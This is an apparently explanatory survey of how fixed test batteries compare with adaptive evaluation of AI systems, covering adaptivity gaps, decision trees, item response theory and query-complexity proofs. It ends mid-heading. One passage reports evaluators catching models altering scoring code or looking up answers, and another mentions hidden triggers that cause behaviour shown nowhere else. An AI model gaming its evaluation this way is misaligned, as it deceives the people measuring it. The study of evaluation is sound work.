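# Fixed test batteries and adaptive evaluation of AI systems: when they match and when interaction gains

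## What a fixed battery and an adaptive evaluation are

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator gives it tests and draws a conclusion from its responses. The evaluator can choose all the tests before seeing any response, which makes a fixed battery, or look at each response before choosing the next test, which makes the evaluation adaptive. Nearly all published benchmarks for language models are fixed batteries. Some exams for people are adaptive, such as the GRE, where later questions depend on a candidate's earlier answers. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation should be adaptive too, partly to reduce its cost. By a 2023 estimate, running one language model through the full HELM benchmark, a broad suite of language tasks, took more than 4,000 GPU hours or $10,000 in API fees.

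A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an evaluator has 1,023 tests, numbered from easiest to hardest, and a model that passes every test up to its skill level and fails every harder one. That level can be anything from 0 (the model fails every test) to 1,023 (it passes them all), which makes 1,024 possibilities. An adaptive evaluator starts with test 512. A pass leaves levels 512 to 1,023 and a fail leaves 0 to 511, so either result rules out half the possibilities. Each later test halves what remains, and after ten tests one level is left. Nine tests could not distinguish all 1,024 levels, because nine pass/fail results have only 512 combinations.

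A fixed list, by contrast, has to contain all 1,023 tests. A model at level 500 and one at level 501, for example, respond alike to every test except number 501, so a list without that test cannot separate them. Likewise, every other pair of neighbouring levels can be separated only by its own test.

A level from 0 to 1,023 has ten binary digits. If the evaluator could instead ask for each digit directly, ten questions written in advance would determine the level, and adapting to the answers would not reduce that number. *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization* (2015) calls this list the "dyadic policy" and gives it as an example of fixed questioning that is optimal when answers contain no errors. Halving the range with pass/fail tests recovers the same ten digits, with a pass for each 1 and a fail for each 0. It has to adapt only because no single pass/fail test reveals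 the second digit in every case. Test 768 reveals it after a pass on the first test, and test 256 reveals it after a fail.

*Twenty questions with noise* (Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman, 2012) showed that a predetermined list can do as well as adaptive halving even when some answers may be wrong, at least if the aim is to minimise expected entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the target's position. So the hundredfold difference in the small case comes from the kind of question a pass/fail test can ask.

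The same dependence appears in harder problems. In *Big Data on the Rise?*, Canonne (2018) compared ways of testing whether an unknown probability distribution over n ordered outcomes is monotone (later outcomes are never likelier than earlier ones) or far from it. With independent samples alone, the number needed grows at least as fast as √n. With conditional queries, where the evaluator names a set and receives one random outcome from it, Canonne gives a method that uses a number of queries that does not grow with n. However, his bound on that number grows roughly as 1/ε²², where ε is the tolerated distance from monotone, so the method should not be considered practical.

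No real model has a clean level either. The usual repair is item response theory, a statistical model that gives each system an ability θ and each test item a difficulty β, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from both. In the version that Zhuang and colleagues set out, an item also has a discrimination α (how sharply it separates neighbouring abilities) and a guessing factor c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(α(θ − β))

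Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With c = 0 and α very large, the curve becomes a step at θ = β, so the system passes every test below its ability level and fails every test above it. At ordinary values, a failed test is evidence, but not proof, that the system's ability is below the test's difficulty, so a search for the threshold has to allow for misleading results.

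### The terms

A query is one test, consisting of an input or task and the response to it. A fixed battery is a set of queries that the evaluator chooses before seeing any response from the system under test. The evaluator may draw the queries at random from a larger pool, and may use other systems' responses to guide the draw. For example, some methods use earlier models' answers to pick a small subset of a benchmark, and that subset is still a fixed battery for the next model.

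In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator chooses later queries based on earlier responses. The transcript is the record of all queries and responses so far, so an adaptive evaluation amounts to a rule that maps each transcript to the next query. Black-box access means the evaluator sees only the system's responses, not its weights or internal activations.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines an evaluation protocol as a rule that selects the items, which may be adaptive, random or both, and an estimator that turns the finished transcript into an answer. The protocol succeeds with tolerance ε and failure chance δ if, for every model in a stated class, the answer lies within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that achieves this. Theorists often require certainty, or else success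 with probability 2/3, as *Nonadaptive quantum query complexity* (2010) does for classical algorithms. For yes-or-no questions, 2/3 is only a convention, since repeating the whole procedure and taking a majority vote can reduce the failure chance to any δ and multiplies the number of queries by about log(1/δ).

The number of queries an evaluator needs depends on the stated class of models. If a model need not have a clean level and might pass any subset of the 1,023 tests, the evaluator can't infer the result of a skipped test from the others. It then needs 1,023 queries to learn all the results, however it chooses them.

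The adaptivity gap is the number of queries the best fixed battery needs divided by the number the best adaptive evaluation needs for the same question. In the small case it is 1,023/10, or about 102. It is 1 either with binary-digit questions or without the assumption of a clean level.

In the literature on stochastic probing, where a decision-maker inspects uncertain options and keeps the best, "adaptivity gap" refers to a different ratio. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) compares the value that the best adaptive and best fixed strategies achieve under the same constraints, on the worst instance. By that measure, the best adaptive strategy never does worse than the best fixed one, as *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) notes. A gap of 3 means three times the value, but nothing definite about the number of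 queries follows from it. In the small case, if both methods are allowed ten tests, halving leaves one level, while evenly spaced fixed tests can leave as many as 94.

A round is a batch of queries that the evaluator sends together. A fixed battery has one round, and a fully adaptive evaluation has as many rounds as queries. Other evaluations fall between these extremes. For the 1,024-level model, an evaluator could send 31 evenly spaced tests, find the block of 32 levels in which the model falls, and send 31 more tests inside that block, for a total of 62 queries in two rounds. Adding the second round gives most of the saving, though five rounds of three tests would reduce the total to 15.

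### An adaptive evaluation as a decision tree

Any adaptive evaluation with pass/fail results can be drawn as a tree. The diagram shows the tree for seven tests and eight levels, 0 to 7. The evaluator starts at the top, gives the test written at each branching point, goes left after a fail and right after a pass, and reads the level at the bottom.

```
                       test 4
                fail /        \ pass
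               test 2          test 6
              /      \        /      \
         test 1    test 3  test 5    test 7
          /  \      /  \    /  \      /  \
         0    1    2    3  4    5    6    7
```

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) defines an adaptive query strategy as this kind of rooted binary tree. The length of the longest path from top to bottom is the number of queries needed in the worst case, which is three in this example. A fixed battery is a tree in which all branching points at the same depth have the same test.

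The tree also limits how much adaptivity can help. An evaluator can give every test in the tree at once and follow the right path afterwards. A tree with q levels of pass/fail tests has at most 2^q − 1 branching points, so a fixed battery of that size can always replace it, as Canonne and Gur (2017) recall in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*. For q = 10 this is 1,023 tests. The small case therefore has the largest gap possible with pass/fail tests. When tests have more than two possible responses, the tree can have more branching points, so the maximum gap is larger.

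Checking a claimed answer takes fewer tests than finding one. If a developer states that its model is at level 500, two tests chosen in advance will prove it if the model passes at 500 and fails at 501. *Between the deterministic and non-deterministic query complexity* (2019) treats the number of queries needed for such a check as a separate quantity, called certificate complexity. Knowledge of the answer may guide the choice of queries, but the responses must still prove it.

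### Four things that go by the name of adaptation

Choosing later tests from earlier responses is what produces the tree. Three other practices often share the name.

An evaluator can fix the order of the tests and adapt only when to stop. If the evaluator gives the 1,023 tests from easiest to hardest and stops at the first failure, a model at level 5 requires six queries and a model at level 1,000 requires 1,001. This stopping rule saves many queries on weak models and almost none on strong ones, and no response changes which test comes next. The twenty-questions literature tends to combine adaptive stopping with adaptive choice of queries. In *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019), an adaptive procedure designs each query from the earlier answers and lets the number of queries vary.

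*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, puts choosing items and deciding when to stop on separate branches of "adaptive evaluation". Of the eight representative methods it tabulates, five only choose items and three only apply a stopping rule. Some other methods give a model a short probe, use its results to pick a tailored subset, and then run that subset in one go. The survey classes these as static because the subset is settled before the main evaluation begins. Counted by rounds, however, such a method is a two-round adaptive evaluation if the probe consists of queries to the model under test.

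A fixed evaluation can contain interactive tasks. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error and tries again is adapting, but the evaluator may have chosen the list of coding tasks months before. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update evaluation resources. Among those from January to August 2026, 95.0% used fixed collections of items, tasks or starting states, 28.2% involved interaction, and 25.1% did both. A language model assigned these labels, and Wang did not check their accuracy by hand. The share involving interaction was 9.5% in the same months of 2024, and the rise would remain if 5% of the labels were wrong. One of Wang's examples, Asuka-Bench, has 50 fixed web-development tasks in which the agent revises its work after feedback from a browser. In *InteractBench* (2026), a set of competitive-programming problems, the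 model under test must query a program that holds a hidden test case, within a query budget.

Whether an evaluation is fixed or adaptive depends on what counts as one query. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, let a single response be a whole interaction and assume that each new evaluation starts from a fresh context. Under this convention, a fifty-turn task is one query, and a fixed set of multi-step environments is a fixed battery. Conversations with a simulated user are a borderline case. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models the user and the language model as each responding to the other, both within one conversation and across several. A test with a simulated user is a fixed battery if the user follows rules set in advance and each conversation counts as one query. It is adaptive if the evaluator reads one conversation before deciding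 how to open the next.

Finally, the developer or the model may adapt to the test. Developers can train towards a benchmark they know, and the US standards agency NIST cites evaluators who caught models altering the scoring code or looking up the answers. Such adaptation undermines the assumption behind all the query counts above that the responses reflect a fixed system doing the task.

### What an evaluation may ask

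The gap also depends on the question. For the 1,024-level model, an evaluator who wants certainty needs these numbers of queries:

| Question | Fixed battery | Adaptive evaluation |
|---|---:|---:|
| What is the average score, to within 5 percentage points? | 9 | 4 |
| Which of two models ranks higher, or are they equal? | 2,046 | 12 |
| Which of ten known models, each at a different known level, is this? | 9 | 4 |
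| Does the model fail any test? | 1 | 1 |
| At what difficulty do its failures begin? | 1,023 | 10 |

Nine evenly spaced tests divide the scale into ten blocks, so using the middle of a block as the estimate of a model's level gives an error of at most 5 points. To rank two models, an adaptive evaluator finds one model's level with ten tests, then gives the other model the test at that level and the test just above it. A fixed battery must give both models every test, because they could be one step apart anywhere on the scale.

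Outside the small case, the question about the average score is the easiest of these questions to answer. Wu and colleagues point out that estimating expected performance from independent random samples requires no assumption about the model's inner structure. Models that are far apart are easy to rank, but ranking close models may require almost the full benchmark, as Ling and colleagues report.

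A separate literature studies how to identify which of several known models is behind a black-box interface. Das and Gupta consider M candidates and assume that, for every pair, some available test produces response frequencies at least η apart (summed over the response categories, so at most 2). Their method is a tournament in which the evaluator repeats the test that separates the current winner from the next candidate, then keeps whichever matches the responses better. For an error chance of at most δ, this takes (M − 1) · ⌈(8/η²) · ln((M − 1)/δ)⌉ queries, or 1,503 for ten candidates with η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Running the tests for all 45 pairs in advance, with the same number of repeats per pair, would take 7,515 queries, five times as many. Both figures are upper bounds, and a better method might lower either one.

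In the table, one test is enough to check whether any failure exists, because the tests are ordered by difficulty and a system that passes the hardest passes all the rest. Real failures need not follow such an order. Wu and colleagues stress that a model can concentrate all its errors on a small set of inputs that the evaluator never queries, with little effect on its average score. The extreme case is a trigger, an input condition under which a system shows a behaviour that it shows nowhere else. Locating a failure is a further task, and adaptive search helps with it only to the extent that responses to nearby inputs give some hint of where to look next.

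### Costs other than queries

Suppose each test is an agent task that runs for three hours. With enough machines, all 1,023 tests run at once take three hours, two rounds of 31 take six, and ten tests in sequence take thirty. Canonne and Gur give this saving in time as a reason to prefer few rounds, even if they require more queries.

Halving also makes models harder to compare. A model at level 100 and a model at level 900 share only one test, number 512. Raw scores are useless for comparison because a model at level 511 passes nine of its ten tests, while a stronger model, at level 512, passes only one. A fair comparison has to use the estimated levels, so it depends on the assumptions behind them. Ling and colleagues add that different test paths make results harder to reproduce, and they recommend logging each model's complete path.

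An adaptive evaluator also needs tests that it will probably never use. Ten queries locate the level only if all 1,023 tests exist and somebody has put them in the right order. Das and Gupta count the effort of acquiring tests separately, as something spent once before any model is tested. They show that finding the set of tests that separates every pair of candidates with the least total effort is a weighted set cover problem. For methods based on item response theory, the equivalent preparation is compiling a table of many earlier models' results on each item, which takes many full runs of the benchmark unless such results are already public.

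## Proofs that a fixed battery loses little or nothing

When 1,023 tests are ordered by difficulty, a fixed battery needs about a hundred times as many queries as an adaptive evaluation to find where a model's failures begin. For several other kinds of question, mathematicians have proved that a fixed battery needs only a few times as many queries, or the same number. Each proof makes assumptions about the systems under test, which an evaluator has to check before using the result.

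### Asking every question in the tree

The simplest bound comes from viewing the adaptive evaluation as a decision tree. With q yes/no queries, the tree contains at most 2^q − 1 questions, and a fixed battery of all of them can replace the adaptive evaluation. For example, seven fixed queries can replace three adaptive ones. The battery reaches the same conclusion about every system, so it is equally reliable. An evaluator who makes random choices along the way can make them all before the start, which leaves an ordinary tree. The replacement requires that no response depends on what else the evaluator sends, which holds if every query starts from a fresh context.

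With q = 20, the fixed battery has 1,048,575 queries. At one cent per query, the adaptive evaluation costs 20 cents and its fixed replacement costs more than $10,000.

A second round removes the need for most of these extra queries. The first round contains the 1,023 questions in the top ten levels of the tree. The responses lead to one point at the bottom of those levels, and the second round contains the ten levels below that point, for a total of 2,046 queries. Four rounds of five levels need only 124. A limited pool of tests also caps the number of queries. If every question in the tree comes from a benchmark of 1,000 items, and the system always responds the same way to the same item, then running the whole benchmark can replace any tree, so the adaptivity gap for a 20-query evaluation is at most 50.

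Canonne and Gur give r^q as the size of a fixed battery that can replace q adaptive queries, each with r possible responses. In free text, a response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take more than 10^469 forms, and each could lead to a different second question. No fixed battery could include that many questions, so the bound puts no practical limit on what adaptive choice could gain. An evaluator can make the bound useful again by grading each response pass or fail and choosing the next question from the grade alone, which reduces r to 2. But this discards the wording of the response, which human testers often use to think of the next prompt.

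### Items the evaluator cannot tell apart

Suppose a benchmark has N items, the model fails k of them, and the evaluator sees nothing that distinguishes one untested item from another. Statisticians call such items exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of any two doesn't change the evaluator's expectations. An evaluator can make items exchangeable by shuffling them and ignoring their content.

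After t tests with j failures, k − j failures remain among N − t untested items, so each untested item fails with probability (k − j)/(N − t). Any rule for picking the next item therefore produces the same distribution of results as going through the shuffled list in order, and a fixed battery with the same number of queries is exactly as good.

The evaluator can still save tests by stopping early. If a model fails 10 of 1,000 items, the evaluator needs 258 tests to see at least one failure with 95% probability, and no method of selecting items reduces that number. Stopping at the first failure lowers the average to about 88 tests. A model with no failures still takes all 258, so the worst case does not change.

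Real test items usually differ in topic and length, and they often come with a record of how earlier models did on them. Evaluators can use item response theory to estimate the items' difficulties from that record. An evaluator who expects adaptive choice to help should be able to name the information that distinguishes the untested items, because without it, choosing among them is no better than a random draw.

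### Averages and other linear quantities

Many evaluations measure an average score or another quantity that depends linearly on the scores, such as the difference between the averages on two topics. A classical theorem, due to Bakhvalov, to Gal and Micchelli, and to Traub and Woźniakowski, covers these cases. It comes from information-based complexity, the study of how many measurements a numerical problem needs. In *On the power of adaption*, Novak (1996) surveyed the results for and against adaptive methods and found that whether they help depends very much on what one knows about the problem beforehand.

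The theorem describes a system by its profile f, the list of its expected scores on all possible items. Scores count as deviations from a neutral value, so a profile of zeros is neutral everywhere. Each query returns one linear quantity of the profile, such as one entry, without noise. The evaluator wants S(f), where S is linear, and knows that f lies in some set F of possible profiles. This set must meet two conditions:

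- It is symmetric: if f is possible, so is −f.
- It is convex: if f and g are possible, so is every mixture of them.

Under these conditions, the best fixed battery of n queries has a worst-case error at most twice that of the best adaptive evaluation with n queries (restated in Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024, *On the power of adaption and randomization*). The proof turns any adaptive evaluation into a fixed battery by taking the queries it asks when every response is zero. Here ‖S(h)‖ denotes the size of an answer, which is its absolute value if the answer is a single number.

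1. Run the adaptive evaluation on the neutral system. Every response is 0, and the evaluator asks some list of n queries. Take that list as the fixed battery.
2. Let h be any possible profile that also gives 0 on the whole list. By symmetry −h is possible, and it gives the same zeros. The adaptive evaluation cannot distinguish h from −h, so it asks the same queries and reports the same answer for both. The true answers S(h) and −S(h) are 2‖S(h)‖ apart, so the report is wrong by at least ‖S(h)‖ for one of them. If c is the largest ‖S(h)‖ among all such h, the adaptive evaluation has a worst-case error of at least c.
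3. Give the fixed battery to a system with profile f. The evaluator picks any possible profile g that matches all the responses and reports S(g). The profile (f − g)/2 is an equal mixture of f and −g, so it is possible, and it gives 0 on the whole list. By the definition of c, half the distance between S(f) and S(g) is at most c, so the error is at most 2c.

If the answer is a single number, such as the average score, the factor of two disappears. All the answers that fit the responses lie in an interval of length at most 2c, so the evaluator can report its midpoint, which is off by at most c.

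The theorem compares errors at the same number of queries, whereas the adaptivity gap compares the numbers of queries needed to reach the same error. Converting between them depends on how fast the error falls with the number of queries, n. Halving the error takes twice as many queries if the error is proportional to 1/n, and four times as many if it is proportional to 1/√n.

For example, suppose a model's score f depends on prompt length, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and changes by at most L per unit of length. If f meets this limit, so does −f, and so does any mixture of two such functions. With n tests, one in the middle of each of n equal intervals, the error in the average score is at most L/(4n), or 5 percentage points for L = 2 and n = 10. The theorem implies that placing the n tests where the score seems to change fastest cannot guarantee a smaller error.

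The conditions also hold when nothing is known about the model, but the guarantee is then poor for both fixed and adaptive testing. Suppose each of 100,000 items can have any expected score from 0 to 1, with ½ as the neutral value. After n queries, the remaining items could all have score 0 or all have score 1, so the average is uncertain by (100,000 − n)/200,000 in either direction. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points therefore takes 90,000 queries, with or without adaptation. If an error of at most 5 points is only required with 95% probability, a random draw of 738 items is enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages. The items can be drawn before testing starts, so a fixed battery achieves this reduction.

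The theorem also has a version for average rather than worst-case error. If the evaluator's uncertainty about the profile follows a Gaussian distribution, choosing a fixed number of queries adaptively doesn't help for linear problems, because the remaining uncertainty depends on which queries the evaluator has asked but not on the responses. *Information of varying cardinality* proves that letting the number of queries vary with the responses can help on average in this setting, but not in the worst case.

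#### Where the theorem fails

The models in the 1,023-test example violate both conditions. Each model passes every test up to some difficulty and fails all the harder ones, so its profile has a single drop. Reversing a profile would give a model that passes hard tests and fails easy ones, and mixing two different profiles would give one with two drops, so neither result belongs to the set.

Dropping only the symmetry condition is enough to let adaptive choice gain. Krieg and colleagues give an example that one can read as a tree of failure categories, in which every category has two subcategories. Each category has a value of at least 0, the values sum to at most 1, and no subcategory has a larger value than the category above it. The evaluator wants to estimate every value to within a small error. An adaptive evaluator can keep looking inside the category with the largest value found so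 far, because everything below a small value must also be small. A simple adaptive method has an error of at most 1/(n + 3) after n queries, so 97 queries give an error of at most 0.01. Any fixed battery of n queries has an error of at least c/(√n · log n) for some constant c, so the number of queries it needs grows almost as the square of the number the adaptive method needs.

Without symmetry, the gain is still bounded. The February survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) could only bound it by a factor that grows as n^(3/2), and called the question "widely open" even for evaluators who make no random choices. In October, *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2026) reduced the factor to 27n, comparing n adaptive queries with 2n − 1 fixed ones. The proof places a large simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or pyramid) inside the set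 of possible profiles and spreads probability evenly over it. Any n responses leave a slice of the simplex in which the answer remains uncertain, and on average these slices are large however the evaluator chooses the queries. For n = 97 the factor is 2,619, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee for a particular battery, so the result matters more for how errors scale with n.

The other exception arises when the evaluator may randomise. Adaptive choice can then gain a lot even when the set is convex and symmetric. Whether this could happen was an open problem for many years, until Heinrich found examples. Some of them use single function values as queries and concern integrals that depend on a parameter, which resemble average scores in many settings at once. Kunsch, Novak and Wnuk found further examples with queries that return any weighted sum of a profile's entries. In one, the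 absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1, and the evaluator wants to estimate every entry to within a small error. The adaptive method's error is smaller than the fixed method's by a factor of order n, up to logarithms. This example differs from ordinary testing because the number of entries grows exponentially with n, and because no test of a single item returns a weighted sum of them all.

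The second step of the proof above fails for randomised evaluators. An evaluator who draws queries at random has a different all-zero list for each draw. A profile h that gives only zeros on one list may give nonzero answers on most of the others, so there may be no single h that fools the evaluator on average. Krieg and colleagues note that the factor returns to 2, even with random choices, when the possible profiles form the unit ball of a Hilbert space (roughly, an ellipsoid) and the error is a Euclidean distance.

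### Telling two known models apart

Suppose an evaluator knows that the system is one of two models, each equally likely, and knows how often each gives every response to every query. This could arise when a customer wants to check that a provider hasn't swapped in a cheaper model. For a query x, let P(r) and Q(r) be the two models' probabilities of response r. The overlap of the query is

b(x) = Σ √(P(r) · Q(r)), summed over all responses r.

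The overlap is 1 if the models respond alike and 0 if they never give the same response. Let b be the smallest overlap among the available queries.

One fixed battery repeats the query with the smallest overlap, b, n times. If each response is a fresh random draw, the overlaps multiply, and choosing the likelier model is wrong with probability at most ½ · bⁿ. Each of the n queries in an adaptive evaluation also has an overlap of at least b, whatever the transcript so far, so the complete transcript has an overlap of at least bⁿ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an evaluator whose transcript has overlap B is wrong with probability at least ¼ · B², which here is at least ¼ · b²ⁿ. For a very small error probability, the fixed battery therefore needs at most about twice as many queries as the adaptive evaluation.

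Suppose one model passes the best test 90% of the time and the other passes it 50% of the time. Then b² = 0.8. Repeating that test 36 times brings the error probability below 1%, and any adaptive evaluation of a set length needs at least 15 queries to reach 1%.

Hayashi in 2009, and Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli in 2013, removed the remaining factor of two. They proved that, when the number of queries is set in advance, the error probability has the same fastest possible rate of decline with and without adaptation. This rate describes the limit as the number of queries grows, so an adaptive evaluator may still save a few queries in a short test.

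Stopping rules do reduce the number of queries. Suppose one model passes a test 60% of the time and another 40%. A majority vote needs about 67 repetitions to tell which model is being tested with an error probability of 5%. An evaluator who stops as soon as passes and failures differ by eight needs 37 on average, with an error probability of 3.8%. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any stopping rule, the expected number of queries multiplied by the information each query gives about the model's identity must reach a threshold set by the error probability. In this example, an error probability of 5% requires at least 33 queries on average. They also show that the expected number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the pass rates as that gap shrinks, so stopping early saves a constant factor at best.

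The argument works only for two models, because the same query then separates them best at every step. With three or more, earlier responses can show which models are still plausible and so change which query is best.

### Tests on pairs of items

Some tests involve two items at once. For example, an evaluator might show a model two statements from a large collection and record whether its views on them contradict each other. The results form a graph, with statements as points and contradictions as links. In what computer scientists call the dense-graph model, the evaluator can query any pair to learn whether it is linked. The task is to distinguish graphs that have some property from graphs that would gain it only if at least a fraction ε of all entries in the table of links changed.

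Goldreich and Trevisan proved that any graph property that an adaptive evaluator can test with q queries has a fixed test with on the order of q² queries. The proof again relies mainly on exchangeability. A graph property doesn't depend on the names of the points, so the evaluator can shuffle the names first, and any point that no query has touched is then a random point. An adaptive evaluation with q queries touches at most 2q points, so the evaluator can draw 2q random points before testing, query all q(2q − 1) pairs among them, and run the adaptive evaluation on the recorded responses. For q = 100, this takes 19,900 queries, compared with more than 10^30 for the full tree.

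For some graph properties, a fixed test needs nearly the square of the number of queries an adaptive test needs. *A Nearly-Quadratic Gap Between Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Property Testers* (Hurwitz, 2011) constructs, for every whole number t from 8 upwards, properties for which the best fixed test needs about q^(2 − 2/t) queries, where q is the number an adaptive test needs. The exponent is 1.75 for t = 8 and 1.98 for t = 100.

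The gap can be smaller for natural questions. The MAX-CUT value of a graph is the largest number of links that can run between the two groups when its points are split into two groups. In the example with statements, comparing this value with the total number of contradictions shows how close the model's views come to forming two camps, each consistent within itself. *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (He, 2026) studies how many queries it takes to estimate the value to within εn² for a graph of n points. It proves that a fixed battery needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ queries, where the best earlier method used 1/ε⁶. The tester draws about 1/ε² points, asks about every pair among them, computes the MAX-CUT value of this small graph exactly and scales up the result.

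He also proved that an adaptive evaluation needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ queries. Goldreich and Trevisan's result allows a fixed battery to need as many as the square of the adaptive number of queries, but for this question it needs at most about the adaptive number to the power 4/3. No known adaptive method improves on 1/ε⁴, so the gap could be anywhere from a constant factor to a factor of 1/ε.

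The lower bounds come from comparing a random graph with one that hides two groups, where links between the groups are slightly more common than links within them. Any single pair has a link with probability ½ in both graphs, so only combinations of responses carry information. For a fixed battery, the informative combinations are closed loops of queried pairs. In the hidden-group graph, the responses around a loop are slightly correlated, and the correlation shrinks rapidly as the loop gets longer. An adaptive evaluator could try to concentrate on pairs for which earlier responses hint at whether the two points share a group. The proof bounds how much such hints can add up to over the complete transcript. ChatGPT generated the technical proofs, which He then rewrote and verified, so the bounds need independent checking more than most.

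The quadratic limit does not extend to sparse graphs, where the evaluator queries a point and receives one of its neighbours. Canonne and Gur cite many properties of such graphs that an adaptive evaluator can test with a number of queries independent of the graph's size, while any fixed test needs at least on the order of √n queries. Each response gives the evaluator a new point connected to the last one, and points drawn at random in advance are unlikely to include it.

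### Many environments at once

An evaluator may want to know a model's average loss in each of the many settings where it is deployed. Wu and colleagues treat each setting, or environment, as a probability distribution over test inputs. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's expected loss, which is between 0 and 1 on each test, to within ε in all m environments, p₁ to pₘ, with at most a δ chance that any estimate is off by more than ε. Testing each environment separately takes on the order of m · log(m/δ)/ε² queries.

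If the environments overlap, one sample can serve them all. The evaluator chooses a single distribution q over inputs, draws the whole battery from it, and reweights the results for each environment. The cost depends on how well one distribution can cover all the others, which Wu and colleagues measure by the chi-squared radius:

V = the smallest value, over all choices of q, of maxᵢ χ²(pᵢ‖q), where χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

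The radius is 0 if all environments are the same. It is never more than m, because the evaluator can use an equal mixture of the environments as q.

The upper bound follows in three steps.

1. For an input z drawn from q, multiply the model's loss by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). Inputs that are more common in environment i than in the sample count for more. The factor q(z) cancels in the expectation, so the weighted loss has exactly the right average for environment i.
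2. Because the loss is at most 1, the average square of the weighted loss is at most the average square of the weight. That equals 1 + χ²(pᵢ‖q), which is at most 1 + V for the best q.
3. Divide the sample into blocks of at least 8(1 + V)/ε² queries. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of any one block is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median of the block averages is off only if at least half the blocks are, and with on the order of log(m/δ) blocks this has probability at most δ/m. Adding up over the m environments gives a total failure chance of at most δ.

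The battery therefore needs on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² queries. For example, suppose there is a pool of a million prompts and 1,000 groups of users, each of which uses half the pool, with every prompt in its half equally common. If q is uniform over the pool, each weight is either 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives 8,478 shared queries for all the groups, whereas separate batteries would take 2,120 each, or 2.12 million in total. The shared battery uses about 250 times fewer queries without any adaptation, but the evaluator must know how common each prompt is in each group. Wu and colleagues assume this knowledge and leave open the case where the evaluator lacks it.

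The method also covers some infinite families of environments. Suppose a prompt has k yes/no features, each present independently with the same probability θ, and each θ from 0 to 1 defines a separate environment. A grid of closely spaced values of θ can represent all the others, and the number of queries grows only as √k, up to a logarithmic factor.

Three lower bounds limit how much an adaptive evaluator can gain. In the first, the environments don't overlap, and each consists of a single input on which the model's failure rate is slightly above or slightly below ½. However the evaluator distributes n queries, some of the m inputs get at most n/m queries each on average, and each input needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. The evaluator therefore needs at least on the order of m/ε² queries in total, which matches separate testing apart from the logarithmic factor.

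The second bound shows why the log m factor is needed. Wu and colleagues construct m heavily overlapping environments, with V at most 1, and m models such that estimating all the losses amounts to identifying the model. Each response provides at most about ε² units of information, whichever query the evaluator chooses, and identifying one of m models takes about log m units. So even an adaptive evaluator needs on the order of log(m)/ε² queries.

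The third bound shows that, under one condition, the number of queries an adaptive evaluator needs also depends on V. Wu and colleagues run the adaptive evaluation on a model that fails every test with probability ½. Its responses contain no information about the inputs, so the evaluator's choices amount to sampling from some average distribution q₀. They then tilt the failure rates slightly up or down and show that the evaluator can't distinguish the tilted models from the neutral one with fewer than about V/ε² queries. The condition is that no environment concentrates on inputs that are extremely rare under q₀. Wu and colleagues expect that a proof without this condition would need new techniques, so an adaptive evaluator might still gain where the condition fails. All three bounds concern averages. For exact correctness on every input, the same paper proves that a large class of models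 defeats both fixed and adaptive evaluators.

### What the proofs have in common

Apart from the brute-force tree, these results hold because the responses don't change which query is best to ask next. Shuffled items, and unseen points in a dense graph, all look the same to the evaluator regardless of earlier responses. The query that best separates two known models is the best one at every step. For linear quantities and for many environments, the hardest systems to measure respond exactly or almost exactly like a neutral system, whose responses don't help the evaluator choose the next query.

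A fixed battery can lose little even when the items have a natural order. Canonne studied an evaluator who can look up the exact probability of any outcome and wants to test whether the probabilities never increase along the order. If they never increase, the distribution is nearly flat on intervals whose lengths grow by a factor of 1 + ε, and these intervals are the same for every such distribution. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1 there are about 120 intervals, so the evaluator can list their endpoints before seeing any response. With n outcomes and constant ε, the resulting fixed test needs on the order of log n queries, and any adaptive test needs at least on the order of log n / log log n.

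In the 1,023-test example, by contrast, each result changes which test is best next, and no list of ten tests can contain the right follow-up to every possible result.

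## Proofs from the conditional-query model of evaluation

In the conditional-query model, the evaluator uses the same kind of query for every question. The adaptivity gap is only a constant factor for some questions, but for others it grows without limit as the number of possible outcomes rises.

In this model, the system is an unknown probability distribution p over N outcomes. The evaluator names a set S of outcomes and receives one outcome x from S with probability p(x)/p(S), where p(S) is the total probability of S. For example, if A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a query on {B, C} returns B 60% of the time. Naming all N outcomes gives an ordinary sample from p. If every outcome in S has probability zero, the usual convention is to return a uniformly random member of S.

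*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2015) studied this model, which Chakraborty, Fischer, Goldhirsh and Matsliah introduced independently. The motivation was that testing requires too many ordinary samples when N is very large. For example, testing whether a distribution over d-bit strings is uniform takes on the order of 2^(d/2) ordinary samples, or about 10^15 for 100 bits (Kamath, 2026, *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples*).

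Many of the results concern testers that decide whether two distributions p and q are equal or at least ε apart in total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all outcomes, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of outcomes. A tester must be right with probability at least 2/3 in both cases, but it may answer either way if the distance lies strictly between 0 and ε. For example, a provider who compresses a model slightly will change nearly every probability by a little, and a tester may or may not flag the change.

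### How the model maps onto a language model

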